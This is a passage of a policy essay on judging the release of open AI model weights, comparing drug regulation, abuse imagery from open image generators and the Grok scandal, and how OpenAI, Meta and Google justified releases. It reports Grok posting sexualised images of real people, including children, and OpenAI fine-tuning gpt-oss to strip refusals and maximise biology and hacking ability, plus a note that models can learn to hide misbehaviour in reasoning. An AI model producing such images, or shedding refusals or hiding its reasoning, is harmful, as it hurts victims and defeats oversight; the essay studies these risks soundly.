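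Even so, natalizumab beats placebo under more plausible weights for PML. The representatives had treated one infection as equal to about 10 cases of worsening disability. PROTECT's *MCDA (Deterministic)*, which covers the fuller of the two models, reports that natalizumab still beat placebo when the researchers raised that number to about 60 and also doubled the infection rate. In the simpler model, with the observed rate and the other weights unchanged, placebo would win only if one infection counted for more than about 150 cases of worsening disability.

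Natalizumab's total also depends on the treatment it is compared with. It falls to 1.013 against interferon, because interferon also prevents some relapses. Flu-like symptoms don't affect the comparison with placebo, but they favour natalizumab over interferon, which causes more of them. Patients in the approved group had often tried interferon without success, so placebo may be the fairer comparison for them, but Nixon and colleagues lacked the data to settle this.

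They were also unsure whether the arithmetic was better than a regulator's overall judgement. The harms that lead regulators to withdraw a drug are usually rare and severe, and a weighted sum gives such harms less influence than people do when they consider everything at once. People tend to overestimate rare risks, which is a reason to prefer the sum, but the way the study set its weights may have undervalued PML. The model also counts ten infections as exactly ten times as bad as one. Nixon and colleagues point out that a regulator could instead give the worst possible score to any infection rate above a threshold. This would work somewhat like a red line, although the other effects could still outweigh it.

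### Comparing a drug with published weights

A government could use the same scoring method for AI, though the rest of the drug system is harder to copy. It could list the effects of publishing a model, set a range for each, and ask people to compare how much it matters to move from the worst to the best end of each range. Some values, however, can't be measured on any common scale.

Natalizumab's trial compared similar patients with and without the drug. A developer can't run a similar trial of releasing weights, because it can't limit published weights to a randomly chosen group. Even for drugs, trials are poor at finding rare harms. If a drug causes an infection in 1 patient in 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial treating 1,000 people will include no cases. Before releasing weights, a developer can test what its model can do and use a period of hosted access to learn how ordinary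 customers use it, but neither tests what people will do once they can alter the model themselves.

A patient who takes natalizumab gets both the benefit and the risk, so it made sense for PROTECT to ask patients how to weight them, and for the FDA, in a summary of its guidance, to call patients "the ultimate stakeholders". Many of the harms from open models, however, fall on third parties. A business that saves money with an open model would weight the benefits and harms very differently from a hospital whose computers an attacker disables with the same model, and averaging their weights would not make the result fair to the hospital.

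Consent raises the same difficulty. A doctor can explain the risk of PML, and a patient whose disease is getting worse may reasonably accept it. Nixon and colleagues note that regulators may tolerate much less risk than patients do, so patients' consent can justify approving a drug that a cautious official would refuse. People who download a model can accept risks only for themselves, so they can't consent to a cyberattack on behalf of its victims. A government would have to decide for the public, as Selgelid argued it should for virus research.

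Drug regulators keep learning about a drug's risks after they approve it. Doctors' reports of PML in people taking natalizumab revealed that the risk rises sharply after two years of treatment, and researchers continued to follow patients. *Design of TRUST, a non-interventional, multicenter, 3-year prospective study* describes a plan to track 1,260 people on the drug at about 200 German centres. Monitoring like this depends on knowing who has the drug, and nobody keeps a list of who has an open model. Investigators can still study attacks afterwards, but they may not be able to tell which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker needed it.

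The largest difference between drugs and published model weights is that drugs can be withdrawn. Natalizumab's makers could end its use in 2005 by stopping supply, because patients needed a new dose every month. A downloaded model keeps working without further supply. In July 2026 members of the US House of Representatives proposed a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. This power could stop a model on a company's own servers, but not private copies of published weights.

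Natalizumab could go on general sale and move to restricted distribution when the danger became clear. For model weights, the restricted stage has to come first, because the developer cannot recall them after release.

### Proposals for an "FDA for AI"

The idea of approving AI models like drugs gained support in Washington in the spring of 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced a bill in 2025 for federal oversight of the most advanced models. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports the White House's objection that heavy regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the president's top economic adviser, said that future models that might create security weaknesses should be released only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according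 to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

The FDA let natalizumab return to the market knowing that it would probably kill some patients, because it would spare many more from disability. Nobody has proved the drug safe, so Hassett's description does not fit it. A rule that allowed the release of only those models "proven safe" would be stricter than drug regulation and would leave out the benefits of release.

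President Trump called off signing a first version of the order in May and signed a revised one on June 2. Under the order, developers may voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. They would next release the models to "trusted partners" chosen together with the government, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). That stage resembles restricted distribution, but the order rules out using the order to create mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, secured the 30-day limit and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it to be compulsory.

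Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) objects that a voluntary scheme cannot bind a developer that is reckless or later stops cooperating. The commentary accepts that the comparison with drugs is imperfect, because a drug is a single compound with a known formula, while a model behaves differently after fine-tuning or when connected to other systems. Tests for many harms are also still disputed, but the commentary makes an exception for cybersecurity, where testers can check whether a model finds and exploits a real flaw. The order tells the National Security Agency and other agencies to develop such tests, and the commentary proposes compulsory review for models that cross the resulting threshold.

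A cyber test is a reasonable place to start, but it would fill in only part of the FDA's grid. It measures a dangerous ability, not how often people will misuse that ability or what defenders would gain from the model. A US licence would also do little about weights that a foreign developer publishes, since Americans can download them and customs officers have no shipment to stop.

Senator Adam Schiff proposed a full licensing system in December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, his MONITOR Act would require approval before developers release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models, and none of the three is law. An office that licensed publishing a model's weights would have to get the decision right the first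 time, without anything like the years of patient records that the EMA had when it reviewed natalizumab in 2010.

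## Open image generators: who gained and who was harmed

In August 2022 the London company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that turns a written description into a picture. OpenAI and Midjourney already ran hosted image generators, but people could download Stable Diffusion, run it on their own computers and change it. They have since shared many thousands of modified versions, including some that draw in a particular style and others that imitate a particular person. The release gave many people a free tool, but it also helped some of them make sexual pictures of real women without consent, and images of child sexual abuse. Gryphon had to forecast the harm from a laboratory pandemic, but researchers can count some of these harms because they have already happened.

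### What people gained

Image generators are useful in architecture, animation, teaching and online advertising, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study. Many people doing this work could have used a hosted generator, so only part of the benefit comes from open weights. Besides the usual advantages of privacy, adaptation and research access, open weights let people make any number of pictures without paying the developer. Sites that host modified versions gain visitors and some income. Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, sold a currency called Buzz, which users could tip to the people who made the models.

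Download counts give a rough idea of the scale. At the time of a study by Hawkins and colleagues, the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face together had about 5 million downloads a month. The team sorted nearly 11,000 modified versions by name and description. On Civitai, versions that imitate real people accounted for 8.5% of downloads and openly sexual versions for 3.4%, so at least 88% of downloads were in neither category. On Hugging Face, openly sexual versions accounted for 9.3% of downloads, and versions that imitate real people for almost none.

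Most use therefore looks harmless, although people who make a model for abuse have good reason to give it an innocent name. Download counts are also a poor measure of benefit or harm, since one person may use a model for a single advertisement and another for thousands of abusive pictures.

### What investigators have counted

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to have them removed, first saw AI-made examples in spring 2023 and published a report on them that October. It identified more than 20,000 suspected AI images that year, according to *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025), a review of the harms. The IWF's later figures cover only realistic images that its analysts have examined and judged criminal under UK law. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are in the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material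 (CSAM)*. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports the newest figures, which cover only still images.

| Period | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the release |

The IWF's count of still images fell by about a third in 2025 and then rose steeply. These swings probably reflect how the images were counted as much as changes in the abuse. The IWF says its totals depend partly on where its analysts search and what the public reports. Its analysts also think some offenders switched from stills to video in 2025, when several developers released open video models. The IWF does not record such switches, and it says only that the open models "may" have contributed to the rise in videos.

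The true numbers are higher, because analysts record an image as AI-made only if its source or metadata suggests it. The IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* warns that the most convincing examples can fool trained staff. The charity acknowledges in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) that AI images are still a small share of all the abuse imagery it deals with. Girls appear in 97% of the illegal AI images from 2025. Many of the pictures depict real children, including past victims of abuse.

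*AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (Tech Times UK, 2026) covers a study by the research institute Childlight, which found that AI-related reports to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children rose from about 4,700 in 2023 to more than 400,000 in 2025. Childlight's researchers caution that these are not confirmed cases. Some of the reports may also have nothing to do with open models, so the rise can't be used to estimate the harm from openness.

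In June 2023, *Generative ML and CSAM*, published by the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection charity Thorn, reported that offenders were making child abuse images with the same open models and techniques that hobbyists had developed for realistic adult pictures. That December, the observatory's chief technologist, David Thiel, found more than 1,000 verified images of child abuse in a large dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Hendrix (2023) reports in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. These images were therefore in the model's training data before anyone misused the model.

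The best evidence about adults is the Oxford study, in which Hawkins and colleagues searched Civitai for models tagged "Celebrity" by their makers, which in practice meant models made to imitate a real person. They found 34,439 such models, downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. In a closer look at popular versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model, they identified 2,083 models that imitated real people, 96% of which depicted women. Some of these women were hardly celebrities, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

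The researchers generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their figures measure how easy it was to get such models rather than how many sexual images people made. About 15% of the Civitai models were tagged "sexy". Far fewer had explicit tags, but Civitai's rules gave makers a reason to avoid them. The figures also leave out models shared privately.

### Who pays and who decides

The table sets out the main effects of releasing Stable Diffusion on each group.

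| Group | What it gains | What it bears | Did it have a say? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Reputation, customers, outside improvements | Some legal risk and bad publicity | Yes, it decided |
| Hosting sites | Visitors and income | Moderation costs | Over what they host |
| Businesses | Cheap pictures and a base for products | Some risk of being associated with abuse | Only over whether to use it |
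| Researchers | A model they can examine and alter | Little | A few helped to build it |
| Ordinary users | A free, private, adaptable tool | Fake pictures they can't easily spot | Only over whether to use it |
| Victims | Nothing from the abuse | Humiliation, fear, harassment | No |
| Police and charities | Some material for research on detection | More images to examine, harder investigations | No |
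| Poorer countries | A tool they can adapt without a foreign subscription | The same abuse, often with fewer police to deal with it | No |

The same person can gain and be harmed, since a victim may also use the model at work. But the gains are mostly small and spread over millions of people, while the worst harms fall on far fewer, most of them women and girls. Children in Britain can report sexual images of themselves through the Report Remove service. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the children believed someone had faked, more than the 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). Not all of those images involved AI.

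AI-generated images of child sexual abuse make police work harder. Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a technology-ethics organisation, told a US government agency that these images make real victims harder to identify. Investigators may spend time looking for a child who doesn't exist, or dismiss a real child as a fake. Some offenders have claimed that genuine evidence against them was AI-generated, a tactic the IWF calls the "deepfake defence".

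The public gave its opinion only after the models were in circulation. In a poll published with the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), 82% of UK adults wanted the government to ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The IWF campaigns for such rules, and few people would say they prefer unsafe design, so the result is weak evidence of how much of the models' benefit people would give up for safety.

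### Why a positive total is not enough

Economists often judge a change that helps some people and hurts others by a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the gainers could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they actually do. A release passes this test if its net value is positive when all its benefits and harms are measured in money.

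Suppose a release brings its developer $10 million and is worth $20 to each of its 9.5 million users. It also leads to sexual images of 10,000 people, who each suffer harm valued at $10,000. These figures are invented.

**$10 million + $190 million − $100 million = +$100 million**

The people who gain could pay the victims $100 million and still keep $100 million. Since they pay nothing, each victim loses $10,000 so that other people can gain $20 each.

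The usual defence of the test works badly for open image generators because the losses keep falling on the same people. The defence is that governments make many decisions, so a person who loses from one will gain from another, and most people gain overall. That is reasonable for roads and trade rules, but a girl whose classmates make fake pictures of her won't be compensated by the next open image model, which is more likely to make things worse for her.

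The $10,000 figure is also doubtful. If it is the amount a victim would pay to prevent the picture, it depends on how much money she has. If it is the amount she would accept to allow the picture, she may refuse any sum, which means no payment could fully compensate her. It is absurd to ask what a victim would accept for an image of child abuse.

Even an agreed sum would be hard to collect. Users download models anonymously, offenders are difficult to trace, and some victims never learn that the pictures exist. The models also bring in very little money. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that all the tips for Civitai's "Celebrity" models came to about $1,500, or roughly 4 cents a model.

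An assessor can account for fairness by using distributional weights, which means multiplying each group's gains and losses by a number that reflects how much they should count. In the example, the release breaks even if a dollar of harm to a victim counts as much as two dollars of gain to a user. If the harm counts for more than that, the release does more harm than good.

Economists usually base these weights on income, because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person. A simple version divides average income by the person's own income, so someone on half the average gets a weight of 2. This would rightly give more weight to the benefit an illustrator in a poor country gets from a free tool. But it would also give less weight to the harm done to a rich film star, and 46 of the 100 most downloaded "Celebrity" models depicted people who work in film or television. Weights based on how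 badly off the harm leaves someone would work better here. As with the patients' weights for natalizumab, somebody has to choose them, and even well-chosen weights don't compensate victims.

### Making somebody pay

Harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in it is called an externality. The developer in the example would release the model even if the harm were ten times larger, because other people bear it. Liability law can change this by making the developer pay for part of the harm, but it is not obvious how large that part should be.

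The developer receives 5% of the total gain of $200 million. If it must pay for 1% of the harm, it profits from the release as long as the harm is below $1 billion, even though any harm over $200 million makes the release a net loss for society. If it must pay for all the harm, it will refuse to release once the harm passes $10 million, which will prevent many worthwhile releases. If it must pay for 5%, it profits only when the harm is below $200 million, which is also when society benefits overall. Victims would then recover only 5% of their losses from the developer, so the rest of their compensation would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps a public fund or a levy on companies that profit from the models.

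A court would also have to decide who caused the harm. One company trains the model, a stranger modifies it, a website hosts the modified version and another stranger makes the picture, possibly in four different countries. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that these long supply chains make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

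Pandey reports that Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to make child abuse images or to distribute such a model, and that developing one can bring up to five years in prison. The law does not target developers of general-purpose models, which protects ordinary uses but gives those developers little new reason to be careful. The government has announced plans to let approved bodies test whether models can make such images, but the IWF complains that companies still have no legal duty to run these tests before release.

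Other laws deal mainly with the pictures. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. AI-made abuse images are still legal in some EU member states, but a proposed directive would criminalise them throughout the EU. Removing a picture helps the victim, but anyone who has the model can make another.

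Hosting sites can restrict which models they host. Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models built for child abuse imagery, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed for realistic pictures of children. Its policy on adults was much weaker because it banned sexual pictures of real people but not models that could produce them. A maker could comply by advertising such a model with a non-sexual picture. Hugging Face banned content depicting people without their explicit consent, but Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 models of real people there.

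A site that wanted to stop this could focus on a small number of accounts. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the 34,439 "Celebrity" models, and one of them had uploaded 975. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people. Such a ban makes new models harder to find, but it can't remove the copies from 14.9 million earlier downloads.

### The Grok scandal and the share due to openness

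At the end of 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, for sexualised pictures of real people, and Grok posted them publicly. Grok's image generator is a hosted system, so its owner could have filtered every picture.

The New York Times (2026) conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of Grok's posts, or 41%, contained sexualised images of women. The posts were made over nine days, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million Grok images and classified 65% as sexualised, which implies about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The New York Times found that this surge of images was larger than the collections of sexualised deepfakes on other websites.

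The campaign group also estimated that about 23,000 of the pictures showed children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This figure is not comparable with the number of AI images and videos that the IWF judged criminal in all of 2025, though it is nearly three times as large. The estimate rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, and a picture can be sexualised without meeting the legal definition of child abuse material.

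Hosted access can clearly do harm on a huge scale when the host is careless, so it would be wrong to attribute every abusive picture made with Stable Diffusion to its open release. In an invented example, if people make 100 such pictures with open models and would have made 30 of them anyway with a hosted service or ordinary editing software, openness has added 70. If the hosted service is as permissive as Grok was, they might have made 80 anyway, and openness has added 20. Hawkins and colleagues note that output filters often make such pictures harder to produce with closed models, so Grok is a poor guide to what a careful company's service would allow.

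Openness probably accounts for a larger share of the child abuse imagery than of the sexualised pictures of adults. Casper and colleagues report that modified open models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images. Offenders have a strong reason to avoid a company's servers, where staff can see what they ask for and report them. For pictures of adults, a permissive hosted service is easier to use than a downloaded model and needs no powerful computer. Some hosted "nudify" services may run on open models, though, in which case openness also contributes to the harm they cause.

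The release of Flux in August 2024 is further evidence that a better open model can add harm even when an older one is already available. Stable Diffusion had been out for two years, but uploads of models imitating real people jumped that month and reached almost 2,400 in December. Flux was better and cheaper to adapt, and 29% of the modified versions of it that Hawkins and colleagues examined imitated real people, compared with 7% for Stable Diffusion. Interest in such models was already growing, so the timing alone doesn't prove that Flux caused the whole increase.

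The operator of a hosted system can also change it after harm occurs. X restricted the Grok feature on 14 January 2026, about two weeks after the surge began, although the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines temporarily banned Grok, according to The Express Tribune (2026).

A remedy can be slow even when there is a company to hold responsible. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*. Ofcom could not investigate the separate Grok service for producing illegal images because the law did not cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Such cases take several months,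 and Ofcom was still investigating X after the European Commission opened its own case on 26 January.

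## How OpenAI, Meta and Google justified releasing weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. It also published an unusually detailed account of how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. OpenAI measured the risk with a long series of tests, but described the benefits in a few paragraphs without figures. Meta and Google have published the weights of large language models for longer, and their stated reasons are similarly unbalanced.

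The larger gpt-oss model has 117 billion weights and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one needs 16 gigabytes of memory, so a good laptop can run it. The licence lets anyone use and alter both models, including for profit.

### The benefits OpenAI named

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) lists the benefits the company expected. Developers would have more tools for research and new products. Companies and governments could run and adapt the models on their own machines. Organisations that can't afford hosted models, particularly in poorer countries, would have a capable model to use. More of the world would build on American models, which OpenAI called "democratic AI rails".

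OpenAI also hoped to help safety researchers. The gpt-oss models write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI avoided training them to make that reasoning look acceptable, because a model trained that way may learn to hide its misbehaviour. Researchers can use the published models to test ways of monitoring reasoning. OpenAI doesn't show customers the full reasoning of its hosted models, so much of this benefit depends on open weights.

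None of these benefits were quantified. Before the release, OpenAI worked with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake on uses such as running the models in-house and fine-tuning them on specialised data. The announcement doesn't report what these partners gained.

OpenAI measured what the models can do. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o3, then one of OpenAI's best hosted models, on a test of conversations about health. OpenAI suggested that open models could matter especially in global health, where privacy and cost are often obstacles. But on a general knowledge test in 14 languages, gpt-oss-120b did worst in two African languages, scoring 72% in Swahili and 62% in Yoruba, compared with 86% and 78% for o3. A Yoruba speaker who can pay for o3 is better off with o3, so the added benefit goes to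 people who can't pay for it or can't send their data abroad. OpenAI didn't estimate how many such people there are.

### Playing the attacker

Users can train away an open model's refusals, so testing whether the released version refuses dangerous requests reveals little about the risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI therefore fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They did not release the altered versions.

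The imagined attacker was a skilled team with good equipment, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but it could not train a comparable model from scratch. This last assumption matters because a team that could build its own model would gain little from OpenAI's.

Wallace and colleagues first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusal rate to almost zero and left it about as capable as before. They then trained one version further on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking competitions. The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused, but the hacking version barely improved. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a good approach too soon.

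OpenAI had also tried a protection that might survive fine-tuning. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved some of the biology data. To test the halving, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without it. The two models did about equally well on biology, so the halving seems to have made little difference.

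### What OpenAI compared the results with

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, defines a "High" level of dangerous ability. A model reaches this level in biology if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, and in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

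OpenAI had already judged o3 below High in both areas, so a fine-tuned gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below High too. In biology, OpenAI also compared the fine-tuned model with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba.

| Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3, hosted and rated below High | A point ahead on one of OpenAI's four main tests, behind on three | 3 points behind on professional-level contests; neither broke into a simulated network unaided |
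| Other open models | Generally ahead, often narrowly | Not compared |

OpenAI concluded that even a well-funded attacker could not fine-tune gpt-oss-120b to reach High capability in either area. Wallace and colleagues thought the release might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but would not advance them significantly.

Some of the differences were too small to rank the models reliably. On a test of practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down, Wallace and colleagues found the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3. But o3 is ahead in the model card, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, gives the gap as 1.2 points. The results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while the card covers the released one. Every model still did worse than good human experts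 on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

When OpenAI began comparing gpt-oss with other open models, the main rival was DeepSeek's R1. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1. While the comparison was under way, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 and Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI ran follow-up tests and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The two releases had therefore lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

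Wallace and colleagues warned that small steps, each measured against a baseline that rises as new models are released, could still take open models to High or beyond. OpenAI's definition of High in biology partly addresses this because it measures a model's help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not its rivals', so the comparison probably overstated how far ahead gpt-oss was. But it also left out how easy each model is to run, which would favor gpt-oss. DeepSeek's R1 has about 671 billion weights, nearly six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, and needs far more expensive hardware. Low running cost is one of the main attractions of gpt-oss for a small clinic, and it would also help a small group of attackers. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use among the factors they left out.

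The hacking results quickly became outdated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated the company's hosted model Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the level above High. Thirteen months earlier, none of the models OpenAI tested had broken into even its easy simulated networks without help. Better tools may also let gpt-oss itself do more. Under its framework, OpenAI treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises to reassess as techniques improve. If gpt-oss did worse on a reassessment, though, OpenAI could only issue a warning, because the weights are already public.

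### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to review its fine-tuning methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For example, it added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and wrote a new test based on procedures that experts had used themselves but were not online.

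METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations and later described the limits of its role. OpenAI would consider only changes that it could make within 14 business days. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI had METR remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions stayed the same. METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea.

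METR's main remaining concern was what counted as "High". OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert standard on three of four biology tests. The fourth, which tests whether a model can find errors in published laboratory procedures, therefore seemed especially important to whether a model counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it shared neither the thresholds nor the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much higher the published scores would have had to be to stop the release.

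The review also left out attackers with more money or skill than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the improved weights. Even if the start-up meant no harm, an attacker could download its model without paying for the retraining. This gap is serious because letting others improve a model is one of the main reasons for publishing its weights.

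### How the framework led to release

Under OpenAI's framework, publishing a model's weights can require a fresh assessment, and the framework calls for fine-tuning tests when the company plans to publish them. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's leaders reviews the results. If a model reaches the framework's High level, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases the model. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

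A High rating would probably have stopped the release of gpt-oss, because anyone with the weights can get around refusals, monitoring and access controls, the framework's main safeguards against misuse. The advisory group agreed that the fine-tuned model stayed below High, so the framework did not require these safeguards and OpenAI could release the weights.

The public's benefit is not part of this procedure. The advisory group judges safeguards based on the model's abilities, the harms they could lead to, how well the safeguards work and the risk that other companies' models already pose. A model below High would pass even if it were useless, and one above it would need the same safeguards however useful it was. The procedure can therefore stop a release but can't show that one is worthwhile. OpenAI's senior leaders make the final decision and may well have discussed the benefits, but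 OpenAI did not publish any weighing of them.

The framework also has a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI described the clause as a response to "shifts in the frontier landscape".

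Fortune (2025) interpreted the clause as allowing OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI's earlier policy had ruled out anything above "medium". The clause is narrower than Fortune suggests, because it lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards but not drop them. Still, if every careful developer adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more careful than the least careful company. The condition on overall risk is supposed to prevent this, but each developer would judge for itself whether it had met the condition.

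OpenAI didn't need the clause for gpt-oss, which was below High. The clause would be hard to use for any open model, because if a rival had published dangerous weights with removable safeguards, OpenAI could hardly show that its own removable safeguards were stronger. The clause also may not last, because Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

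### Meta's changing case for openness

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for openness in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which accompanied the open model Llama 3.1. He wrote that developers want to adapt models, protect their data and avoid depending on one supplier. He also argued that openness would stop a few companies from controlling AI, and that outside scrutiny would make models safer. He proposed judging the risk of misuse by whether a model helps people do more harm than they could with information they can quickly find through a search engine.

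Unlike OpenAI's announcement, Zuckerberg's letter gives a figure for an added benefit. He wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B for about half the cost of using a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This compares open weights with a real alternative, as a net assessment should. But it only compares prices for one kind of user, and he did not multiply the savings by the number of users or weigh them against any harm.

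Meta also tested whether Llama 3 helped people do harm. In one trial, 62 of its employees attempted hacking tasks with and without the model, and in others, volunteers planned fictional chemical and biological attacks. Meta found no significant advantage over using the internet alone. Wallace and colleagues cite the Llama 3 report as an example of estimating harm by how often the released model refuses. That is a little unfair, since Meta also ran these trials. However, Meta did not report giving its volunteers a version that it had fine-tuned for attacks, so the objection that it tested only the model as released is still reasonable.

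In February 2025 Meta set limits in its *Frontier AI Framework*. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, and it would stop developing one that uniquely made such an attack possible. Meta's criteria partly informed those that OpenAI uses to decide which dangers to track. One of OpenAI's criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning nobody could already cause it in the same way with existing tools. Both companies' frameworks therefore consider added risk when choosing which risks to cover, but they have no equivalent test for added benefits.

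Then Meta became less committed to openness. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called this a clean break with Llama, although Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open models.

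The first came on 10 August 2026, when Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer. Thurrott's *Meta Releases Open Source, Open Weight Version* describes the model as based on Muse Spark and designed to carry out tasks on a user's own machine. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish weights for a version of the more advanced Muse Spark within weeks. In an essay, Zuckerberg again argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he also described open American models as critical to competing with Chinese ones and urged the US government to support them.

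The public benefits that Zuckerberg described in 2024 were much the same in 2026, so they can't explain why Meta closed its best model in April and promised to open a version of it in August. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* instead points to the rising cost of running AI and to businesses that want control over their models. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* notes that Chinese open models had taken a large share of downloads while Llama stalled. It adds that Meta promised only "some" open models and "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2, so the company can still hold things back. Both analyst firms are inferring Meta's motives from outside, but market changes fit the timing better than the public benefits do.

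### Google's reasons for Gemma

Google publishes a family of small open models called Gemma and keeps its larger Gemini models closed. Its first technical report on Gemma, in 2024, comes closer than OpenAI's documents to claiming that the benefits of release outweigh the risks. The Gemma team expected the models to help with research, auditing and new products. They pointed to earlier Google releases, such as the language model BERT, as evidence that sharing research is beneficial. They admitted that nobody could undo the release and that the harms of open models were not yet well defined.

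Google argued that Gemma would have a negligible effect on overall risk because larger and more capable systems were already available, and concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. This may well be right for such small models, but the larger systems reduce Gemma's added benefit as well as its added risk. The added benefit would have to come from something those systems lacked, such as the ability to run privately on a cheap machine.

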